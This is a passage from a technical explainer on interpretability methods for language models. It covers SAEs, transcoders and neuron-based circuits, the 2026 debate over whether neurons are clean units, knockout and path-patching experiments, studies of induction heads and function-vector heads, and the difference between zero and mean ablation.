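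A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore has to approximate the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only has to reconstruct a vector that the model has already computed. Researchers have built whole circuit graphs out of transcoder features.

Both methods study a substitute for the model. The difference between x and x̂ contains whatever the learned features missed, and nobody has described it. Arora and colleagues list other defects. A feature can split into several narrower ones, and a specific feature can absorb some of the cases that a general one should cover. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated the effect of the reconstruction error. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with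 less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate is extrapolated from scaling curves and describes the SAEs of two years ago. But it covers only a single SAE, and a circuit needs SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

A readable feature may also be weak evidence of what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions in a dead salmon that predicted social emotions.

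In an ordinary model, the true features are unknown, so learned features can't be checked against them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model whose true features are known. It is a five-layer transformer for children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only the eight strongest can be active at a time. The layer's output is a sum of eight vectors, one per active neuron, which is the kind of decomposition that SAEs and transcoders are meant to recover. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer and compared each true neuron vector with its closest learned counterpart. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The test was fairly generous, because both had the right number of features and the right number active, which are unknown for a real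 model.

### The case for returning to neurons

Given these drawbacks, several groups reexamined in 2025 and 2026 whether neurons were really such poor units of analysis. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured the wrong numbers. Much of the circuits literature used as its baseline the individual coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. There is little reason to expect each coordinate to mean something on its own, since the layer's second matrix can mix the neurons' activations freely. There is more reason to expect this of the activations themselves, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

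One comparison of circuit units used Llama 3.1 8B and prompts that call for a singular or plural verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layers' output coordinates. SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons when each unit's importance was estimated by averaging gradients over several steps between a contrast prompt and the original. A newer method needs only a single backward pass, in which fixed multipliers replace the nonlinear operations. With this method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's verb preference almost perfectly, and neuron circuits needed about as few units as SAE circuits.

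In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The experiment is persuasive about those neurons but less so about the whole circuit, because choosing 23 of 257 neurons for their descriptions favours a simple explanation, and intervening on the group labelled "state" did not change the top answer. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

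In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much more ambitious argument that superposition was a misreading from the start. Its author, Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, co-wrote "Zoom In" and revisits its examples. According to the new paper, the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. In place of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's range grows in steps during training, each closely related to the last. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

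Cammarata reports preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained obscure. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, in an older model and with weaker tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it and on what counts as one function, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

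In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic measurements, also from Goodfire, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every run, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and found that most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest.

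They also tested whether a short description of a neuron predicts its behaviour. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since knowing the rough topic would often be enough. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement would. The descriptions are therefore good but incomplete, and they work best where the neuron fires strongly.

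Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, reach a similar view by examining what neurons write. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, finds that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, although they needed no labelled examples.

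### What the critics found

The most detailed reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026), applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary models, though only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

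The same post questions Goodfire's headline figure. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the Qwen model's shared expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse, but less strikingly so. Neurons inside experts may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The critics haven't yet run that check on the model Goodfire used or tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

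These counts are consistent with Arora and colleagues' findings, because preserving every prediction on ordinary text is much harder than reproducing one choice between "is" and "are". But they suggest that a whole model would be hard to understand even if its neurons were readable, since there would be 286,000 of them to read for each token.

Other evidence suggests that superposition is real, at least in small models. In the one-layer transformer that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. The Anthropic note attributes it to interference, a side effect of representing thousands of tokens in a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues deliberately produced polysemantic neurons by training an ordinary MLP layer to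 imitate their sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Neither result shows how common superposition is among the neurons of a large model. Interference in the residual stream can coexist with readable neurons, and a layer trained to imitate a much wider one can hardly avoid mixing the wider layer's neurons.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports broader objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*,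 testingthewaters (2026) also objects that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the results hold for those labs' unpublished architectures.

There is good evidence that neurons can serve as units in a circuit, and anyone who trains an SAE or a transcoder for that purpose should now have to show that it works better than neurons. The evidence for the claim that superposition was an error is much weaker. For language models, it depends heavily on one research group's judgement of which contexts are related, and people with different ideas of relatedness could sort the same examples differently.

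### Training models to be readable

Another approach changes the model instead of the unit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models with sparse weights, which are also the subject of a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The sparse models have many more neurons, but training holds most of the weights at zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. Researchers can then trace a computation along those connections. For simple behaviours, OpenAI reports small, understandable circuits that are sufficient to produce the behaviour, though separate tests are needed to check whether such circuits are faithful to the model.

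Korznikov and colleagues' model for children's stories has ordinary weights, but at most eight neurons per layer can be active at once. This limits how many neurons a researcher has to consider on a given input, whereas sparse weights limit how many connections a researcher has to trace. To score readability, the team had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then use the description to pick out new passages that activate it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy averaged 87% for the sparse model, 60% for an ordinary model with the same loss, and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width, so greater width accounts for only a small part of the gain.

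According to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models trained to be sparse, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. These models compute with the neurons themselves, so analysing the neurons introduces no reconstruction error. However, a circuit in a small sparse model may differ from the one that an ordinary model uses for the same behaviour.

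## Knocking out a component

A knockout can test the hypothesis that head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small copies the name that appears once.

### The procedure

On the Mary and John prompt, the steps are these:

1. Run the intact model and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run the model on the same prompt again and intercept the output of head 9 in layer 9. Everything up to this point is identical to the first run.
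3. Overwrite that output with a replacement vector.
4. Let the rest of the model run as usual. The other heads in layer 9 are unaffected, but the MLP layer in that block and all later layers compute new activations from the changed residual stream.
5. Record the new logit difference and compare it with the old one. Repeat for many prompts and average.

Miller and colleagues write the output of the altered run as M(x | do(a = ã)), where M is the model, x the prompt, a the activation and ã its replacement. If M stands for the score, the effect of the knockout is

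effect = M(x) − M(x | do(a = ã))

The "do" comes from causal inference and marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed. If a researcher instead compared prompts on which the head's output is naturally large with prompts on which it is small, the second group would probably contain fewer names, and that alone could make the logit difference smaller. Overwriting the activation on a fixed prompt rules this out, because the two runs differ only in that activation and its effects.

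### What a drop in the score shows

If the score falls on the prompts tested, the intact model depended, on those prompts, on whatever distinguishes the component's output from its replacement.

Knocking out a component can reduce performance even if that component doesn't compute the answer. For example, the induction circuit that completes "Mr D" with "urs" fails without its previous-token head, but at the relevant position this head writes information about the earlier "D" and nothing about "urs". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of finding localization, which identifies the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour but leaves open what they compute.

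A drop does not show that the component is sufficient either. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the head's output on "Nobel Peace" is overwritten with its output on random words, the model no longer predicts "Prize". Overwriting the neuron or either word's embedding has the same result, so all four are necessary.

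The reverse experiment runs the model on random words and restores one activation at a time from the "Nobel Peace" run. Restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because the neuron also needs "Peace". Only restoring the neuron's activation does, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because that activation already reflects the head's output and both embeddings. Similarly, restoring the final vector of the residual stream would recover any answer without showing how the model computed it.

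The neuron in this example acts as an AND gate, because it needs both words. With an OR gate, where either of two heads is enough, the results are reversed. Knocking out one head changes nothing, because the other still works, while restoring either one brings the answer back. Real models contain heads that compensate for each other this way, so a knockout with no effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing.

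### Six choices

Two researchers who knock out the same circuit may run different experiments. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a knockout, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination. The right-hand column below gives the choices Wang and colleagues made when they tested their finished IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
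|---|---|---|
| Size of unit | layer, head, MLP layer, neuron, learned feature | heads |
| What to cut | node, edge, path | nodes |
| Replacement value | zeros, an average, the activation from another input, noise | an average |
| Token positions | all, or only some | only some |
| Direction | destroy the signal, or restore it | destroy |
| Set | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

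How much a knockout removes depends on the size of the component and the positions where it is overwritten. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a name mover head contributes to the answer at the final "to", but it also produces an output at every earlier position. Overwriting its output at every position also removes those earlier outputs, which a later head may use.

Direction and set combine into four ways to test a whole circuit with an original prompt and a contrast prompt:

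| Prompt the model runs on | Activations overwritten | Taken from | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | the circuit | contrast | the behaviour disappears |
| contrast | the circuit | original | the behaviour returns |
| original | everything else | contrast | the behaviour survives |
| contrast | everything else | original | the behaviour stays absent |

Both middle rows compare the circuit's performance with the full model's, but the test in the third row can be stricter. When a researcher restores the circuit's activations in a contrast run, components outside the circuit can read the restored outputs and pass them on, so the signal reaches the model's output partly by routes that the circuit doesn't include. The third row's test blocks those routes by overwriting every connection outside the circuit.

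Such details can change the conclusion about a circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by overwriting whole heads, and it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, which gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis used the circuit's own token positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must be missing something that works against that name. Overwriting at every token position consistently gave lower scores.

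### Nodes, edges and paths

A node knockout replaces a component's output for every later component, while an edge knockout replaces it for only one. Edge knockouts are possible because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. To cut the connection from head A to a later head B, a researcher subtracts A's output from B's input, adds the replacement, and leaves the stream unchanged for everything else. The researcher can also limit the change to B's queries, keys or values.

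The two kinds of knockout can disagree. Consider three hypothetical models, each with a logit difference of 3:

- **Relay:** A has no direct effect on the logits. B reads A's output and adds 3.
- **Side by side:** A adds 2. B adds 1, based on information that doesn't come from A.
- **Correction:** A adds 4. B reads A's output and subtracts 1.

With zeros as the replacement, and assuming that B adds nothing if it depends on A and reads zeros, the logit differences are:

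| Intervention | Relay | Side by side | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knock out node A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knock out node B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cut the edge from A to B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Cut the edge from A to the output | 3 | 1 | −1 |

In the side-by-side model, both heads matter but the edge between them does not. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this can happen in a transformer when a layer reads from different directions of the residual stream than an earlier layer writes to. An algorithm that finds the important nodes and then includes every edge between them would wrongly include this edge. Miller and colleagues found this rule in earlier work.

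Knocking out A gives the same result in both models, although A contributes to the output only through B in the relay model and mostly directly in the correction model. Cutting the edge from A to B distinguishes them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones, and cutting individual connections last. There are many more connections than components to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

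Wang and colleagues isolated connections with a procedure they named path patching. They first run the model on the original and contrast prompts and save the activations. In a third run, on the original prompt, they replace the sending head's output with its output from the contrast prompt and hold every other head at its original output. They record the receiving head's resulting query, key or value vector. In a fourth run, again on the original prompt, they insert only this recorded vector and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the connection. If the receiver is the end of the residual stream instead of a head, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Since the procedure freezes only attention heads, a route through an MLP layer still counts as direct.

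A path runs all the way from the input to the output. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to its input, the output is

G(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path: through both layers, through f₁ only, through f₀ only, and through neither. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat these as four separate inputs:

G = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

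Researchers can test whether the path through both layers matters by feeding a different text to x₃ and the original text to the other three. This is a version of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect. It is the most precise of the three interventions but the least practical in deep models, because every added layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2²⁴ paths, or almost 17 million, even if each layer counts as one unit.

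Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the textbook account of the induction head in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They kept the three routes in that account: from the current token to the query, from the previous-token head to the keys, and directly from the copied tokens to the values. They fed other, randomly chosen text into every other route to the model's two induction heads. On their scale, 0% is as bad as assuming the induction heads have no effect, and 100% means the same loss as the intact model on every token.

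The textbook routes together scored only 28%. Each part of the account scored higher individually, at 64% for the values, 49% for the queries and 53% for the keys. Adding routes through which first-layer heads process the same tokens raised the combined score to 49%, but barely improved the score for the keys. That suggests the induction heads also use tokens further back than the previous one, as Elhage and colleagues' correction to their paper had indicated. The account includes the right heads but leaves out some of what passes between them. Knocking out whole heads would not have revealed this gap.

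### Knocking out induction heads

The best-known early use of knockouts on a general ability is Olsson and colleagues' study of in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The team analysed 34 transformers at many points during training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. Their measure was

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

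averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of context predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is negative.

In every model with more than one layer, this ability appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before that window, the loss was lower at token 500 than at token 50 by less than 0.15. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token about one and a half times the probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. The shared timing could have had some other cause, so the team knocked out the heads by replacing their outputs with zeros.

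They distinguished two versions of ablation. A full ablation sets a head's output to zero and lets everything later recompute, including the attention patterns of later heads. A pattern-preserving ablation also zeroes the head's output but keeps every attention pattern as it was in the intact model, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. Later heads therefore attend to the same positions, and the knockout can only change what they copy from there.

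The main results use pattern-preserving ablation, and this choice affects which heads can appear important. A previous-token head helps an induction head by changing where it attends. If the researcher freezes the attention patterns, the induction head still attends to the right token after the previous-token head is removed. Pattern-preserving ablation therefore makes the induction head, which copies the answer, appear important and the previous-token head appear almost unimportant, while a full ablation would show that both matter.

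From the abrupt change until the end of training, induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning in small models without MLP layers. Knocking out most other heads made in-context learning look better. The score is the loss late in the context minus the loss early in it, so it improves (becomes more negative) if a knockout damages early predictions more than late ones. For example, if a knockout raises the losses at tokens 50 and 500 from 4.0 and 3.6 to 4.3 and 3.7, the model predicts worse at both positions, but its score improves from −0.4 to −0.6. The researchers attribute the better scores to tokens that are predictable in two ways, where copying from the context takes over if ordinary prediction fails.

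In small models with MLP layers, the knockouts also showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues were less certain that the heads account for most of it. Removing a head changes the inputs to every later MLP layer, which could disrupt neurons unrelated to the head's function. An MLP layer might also rely on two heads but work nearly as well with one, in which case knocking out either head would understate its importance.

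They ran no ablations on their full-scale models because of the compute required, so their evidence for large models was only correlational. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the compute needed to run the model grows in proportion to the parameters. Knocking out each head in turn therefore takes compute roughly proportional to N^1.33 for a model with N parameters. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the experiment takes about 10,000 times as much compute on the largest as on the smallest. Each knockout also had to run on 10,000 examples at every saved point in training.

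### Larger models and few-shot learning

Later researchers saved computation by removing groups of heads from trained models, and they also used a different measure. The term "in-context learning" usually means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new case.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. They ranked all the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. After ten examples, the accuracies were:

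| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads eliminated roughly three quarters of its gain over guessing. The control matters because removing 3% of heads at random already lowered Llama's accuracy by nearly 12 points. The damage also varied by task. When Llama had to recognise pairs of word categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal, removing the top 1% of heads lowered its accuracy by only 3 points after ten examples, while removing the top 3% lowered it by 30.

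The rows for blocked attention come from a narrower intervention that leaves the heads in place. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed similar tokens earlier, and the intervention blocks this attention for every token. Blocking it did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in Llama, and more damage than removing them in InternLM. This may be because softmax redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, so the head copies misleading information, whereas the average that replaces a removed head's output carries no information about the current prompt.

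Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but note that their method cannot show whether there are others. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with heads that carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task that two groups had found in 2023. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task, such as giving antonyms, without useful examples in the prompt.

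Researchers identify function-vector heads with a restoring experiment. They shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, then replace one head's output with its average over prompts with correct examples. The head's score is the resulting increase in the model's output for the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt calculated this score and an induction score for every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven models. But the scores were correlated, and the top heads on one score typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

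This correlation can make knockout results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than it did for random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they repeated the experiment and spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The main experiments replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages, and the finding also held with zeros and with the outputs of other heads.

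The ranking was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap between the losses at tokens 50 and 500. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Some of it remains, because in the smallest models neither kind of head affected the gap clearly more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found a strong effect in theirs. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, including the models, the replacement value, and whether attention patterns stayed fixed.

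Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training and found that many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, while none changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. That would explain the correlation, though not the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

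The case for function-vector heads is good, but the comparison somewhat favours them. The function-vector score measures how much a head affects answers on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt chose heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another, which prevents direct leakage, but heads that affect one set of few-shot tasks are likely to affect another.

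Yin and Steinhardt's result also doesn't simply overturn Crosbie and Shutova's. The earlier study did not spare function-vector heads, so removing those heads may have caused some of the effect it found. Blocking attention doesn't settle the matter either, because in the letter tasks it stopped heads from attending to the labels of earlier examples, which any head that works out the task from those examples might need. But those tasks used meaningless labels and arbitrary patterns, for which looking up a similar earlier case is an obvious method, whereas Yin and Steinhardt mostly tested familiar language tasks, which a model may only need to recognise. Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, while sparing the function-vector heads, would help to separate these explanations.

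## Zero ablation and mean ablation

The knockout procedure overwrites a head's output with a replacement vector, which the researcher chooses. Olsson and colleagues used zeros when they knocked out induction heads, while Wang and colleagues used averages when they tested their IOI circuit. The two methods can give opposite results for the same head. According to the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, zeroing one head in Google's Gemma-2-2B weakened a learned feature by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average strengthened the feature by 7%.

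### Definitions

Let h(x) be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at one token position when the model runs on prompt x. The two methods are then

zero ablation: replace h(x) with 0

mean ablation: replace h(x) with μ, where μ = E[h(x′)]

E denotes the average over a set of prompts x′, called the reference distribution. A different reference distribution gives a different μ, so a description of a mean ablation experiment is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

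Zero ablation and mean ablation both use a replacement value that stays the same for every prompt, so the value carries no information about the prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call any method with this property a total ablation. By that standard, the two methods remove the same amount of information and differ in the value they substitute.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of the heads that matter in reasoning models, make the difference explicit by splitting the activation in two:

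h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on this prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x), so any disagreement between the two methods must come from μ.

### When the path to the output is linear

The algebra is simplest if the head affects the score along one linear path, so that it contributes w · h(x) for some readout vector w. The head's direct path to the logit difference is of this kind if we ignore layer normalisation, with w = W_U[Mary] − W_U[John]. The effect of a knockout is the intact score minus the new one:

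effect of zero ablation = w · h(x) − w · 0 = w · h(x)

effect of mean ablation = w · h(x) − w · μ = w · (h(x) − μ)

The first line equals the logit projection that researchers use to read a head's output, so zeroing the head gives no information beyond that projection along this path.

Now average over the reference inputs. If w were the same for every prompt, the effects of mean ablation would average to exactly zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. But the right answer changes from prompt to prompt, and so does the direction that favours it. Writing w(x) for that direction gives

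average effect of mean ablation = E[w(x) · h(x)] − E[w(x)] · μ

This is the covariance of the head's output with the answer direction, summed over coordinates. It is large if the head writes more than usual in the direction of "Mary" when "Mary" is right, and likewise for "John". The average effect of zero ablation is the same covariance plus E[w(x)] · μ, a term that depends only on averages.

Suppose "Mary" is the correct name on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, and a head always adds 6 to the logit of the correct name and 2 to the logit of the wrong one. Averaged over the prompts, the head adds 4 to each name's logit.

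| Score | Average effect of zero ablation | Average effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right name | 6 | 2 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 4 |

The head looks three times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation if we measure the logit of the right name, because 4 of the 6 points come from promoting both names on every prompt. The two methods agree if we measure the logit difference, because each name is right as often as it is wrong, so the average answer direction is zero and the extra term vanishes. When the names are balanced and the path is linear, replacing the head's output with any constant has the same average effect on the logit difference.

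If zero ablation and mean ablation give different results for logit difference on balanced prompts, the cause must be a nonlinear step between the head and the output, such as layer normalisation, a later head's softmax or an MLP layer.

### A neuron that needs the constant

An invented case shows how this happens. A head writes a single number, 12 if the right name is "Mary" and 8 if it is "John", so its average is 10. Some other component writes an unrelated signal u, which is either +1 or −1. A later neuron reads both:

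neuron = ReLU(head + u − 7)

ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

| Head's output | Neuron when u = +1 | Neuron when u = −1 | Effect of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (Mary) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 (John) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 (mean ablation) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact model, the name changes the neuron's activation by 4 and u changes it by 2. Mean ablation removes the effect of the name and keeps the effect of u, which is the right result for a head that carries only the name. Zero ablation turns the neuron off, so the effect of u disappears too. A researcher studying a behaviour that depends on u would see the behaviour break down and wrongly conclude that the head carries u.

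The zero-ablation result is still a fact about the model. The neuron can pass u on only if something supplies a number near 10, and the head happens to supply it. But if the head wrote +2 and −2 instead, and the neuron added 3 instead of subtracting 7, every output would stay the same. In this second model, zero ablation and mean ablation are identical because the head's mean output is 0. Moving a constant from one part of a model to another thus changes the result of zero ablation but not that of mean ablation.

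Real transformers contain constants of this kind. In GPT-2, a head computes A(x W_V + b_V)W_O, where b_V is a bias vector. Each row of the attention pattern A sums to one, so the head adds b_V W_O at every position, whatever the text is. The attention layer also has a bias shared by all its heads. Moving b_V W_O into that shared bias would not change the model's predictions, but it would change the effect of zeroing the head.

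Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise states that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

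*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) recounts an argument by Neel Nanda about a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. Zeroing such a head could ruin the model even though its output is unrelated to the text. The paper studies a small transformer that continues number sequences. Replacing the outputs of its first-layer heads with averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. This is good evidence that the model makes little use of the variation in these heads' outputs, but it doesn't show that the model would work without the heads, since their average output was still there.

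### How far zero is from the middle

Zero ablation can also add a misleading signal, which is worse than removing a bias. In the neuron example, the head's output is lower for "John" than for "Mary", and zero is lower than both. A later component that treats low values as "John" would treat zero as an extreme case of "John".

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put a number on this. They take a pair of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. If the activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2, and a replacement value v has the dose

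λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 is the original activation, 0 removes the signal that distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation. For the invented head, m is 10:

| Prompt | Dose of mean ablation | Dose of zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary (a = 12) | 0 | (0 − 10)/(12 − 10) = −5 |
| John (a = 8) | 0 | (0 − 10)/(8 − 10) = +5 |

Zero ablation inserts the wrong name at five times its natural strength on the "Mary" prompt and makes the right name five times as strong on the "John" prompt, so it doesn't remove the name in either case. The experiments in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* suggest that such extreme doses are a poor guide to how a model normally works. In four language models judging whether statements were true, the contributions of many later components changed almost linearly for doses between −1 and 1, the range in which activations naturally fall. Below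 −1, the response levelled off.

The formula implies that zero is neutral for a pair of prompts only if their midpoint is zero. The mean has a similar but milder problem, because an average over many pairs may not match the midpoint of any one pair. In the invented example the two match because there is only one pair.

Li and Janson use the more general term "spoofing" for this problem, in which a knockout lowers the score by inserting misleading information. A spoofed model may treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A knockout can also lower the score by deletion, which removes information that the model used. A researcher who wants to know how much a head's information matters is interested only in deletion, but the drop in the score includes both effects.

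### What mean ablation misses

Mean ablation can also mislead. For example, if a head writes the same vector on every prompt in the reference distribution, then μ equals that vector, δ(x) is zero, and mean ablation changes nothing, so the head will look useless however much the model depends on it.

Every IOI prompt calls for a name, for example. A head that raised the logits of all names equally on every prompt could be why the model outputs a name instead of "the" or "her". Mean ablation over the same kind of prompt would leave this head's contribution in place. Zero ablation would remove it, and the researcher would notice if the score could detect the loss. The logit difference between two names would not detect it, because both logits would fall by the same amount.

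A second failure arises if the mean is a value that the component never takes. Let an activation be 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half. Its mean is 5. Let two later neurons read it:

| Activation | ReLU(activation − 8) | ReLU(activation − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 (mean) | 0 | 3 |

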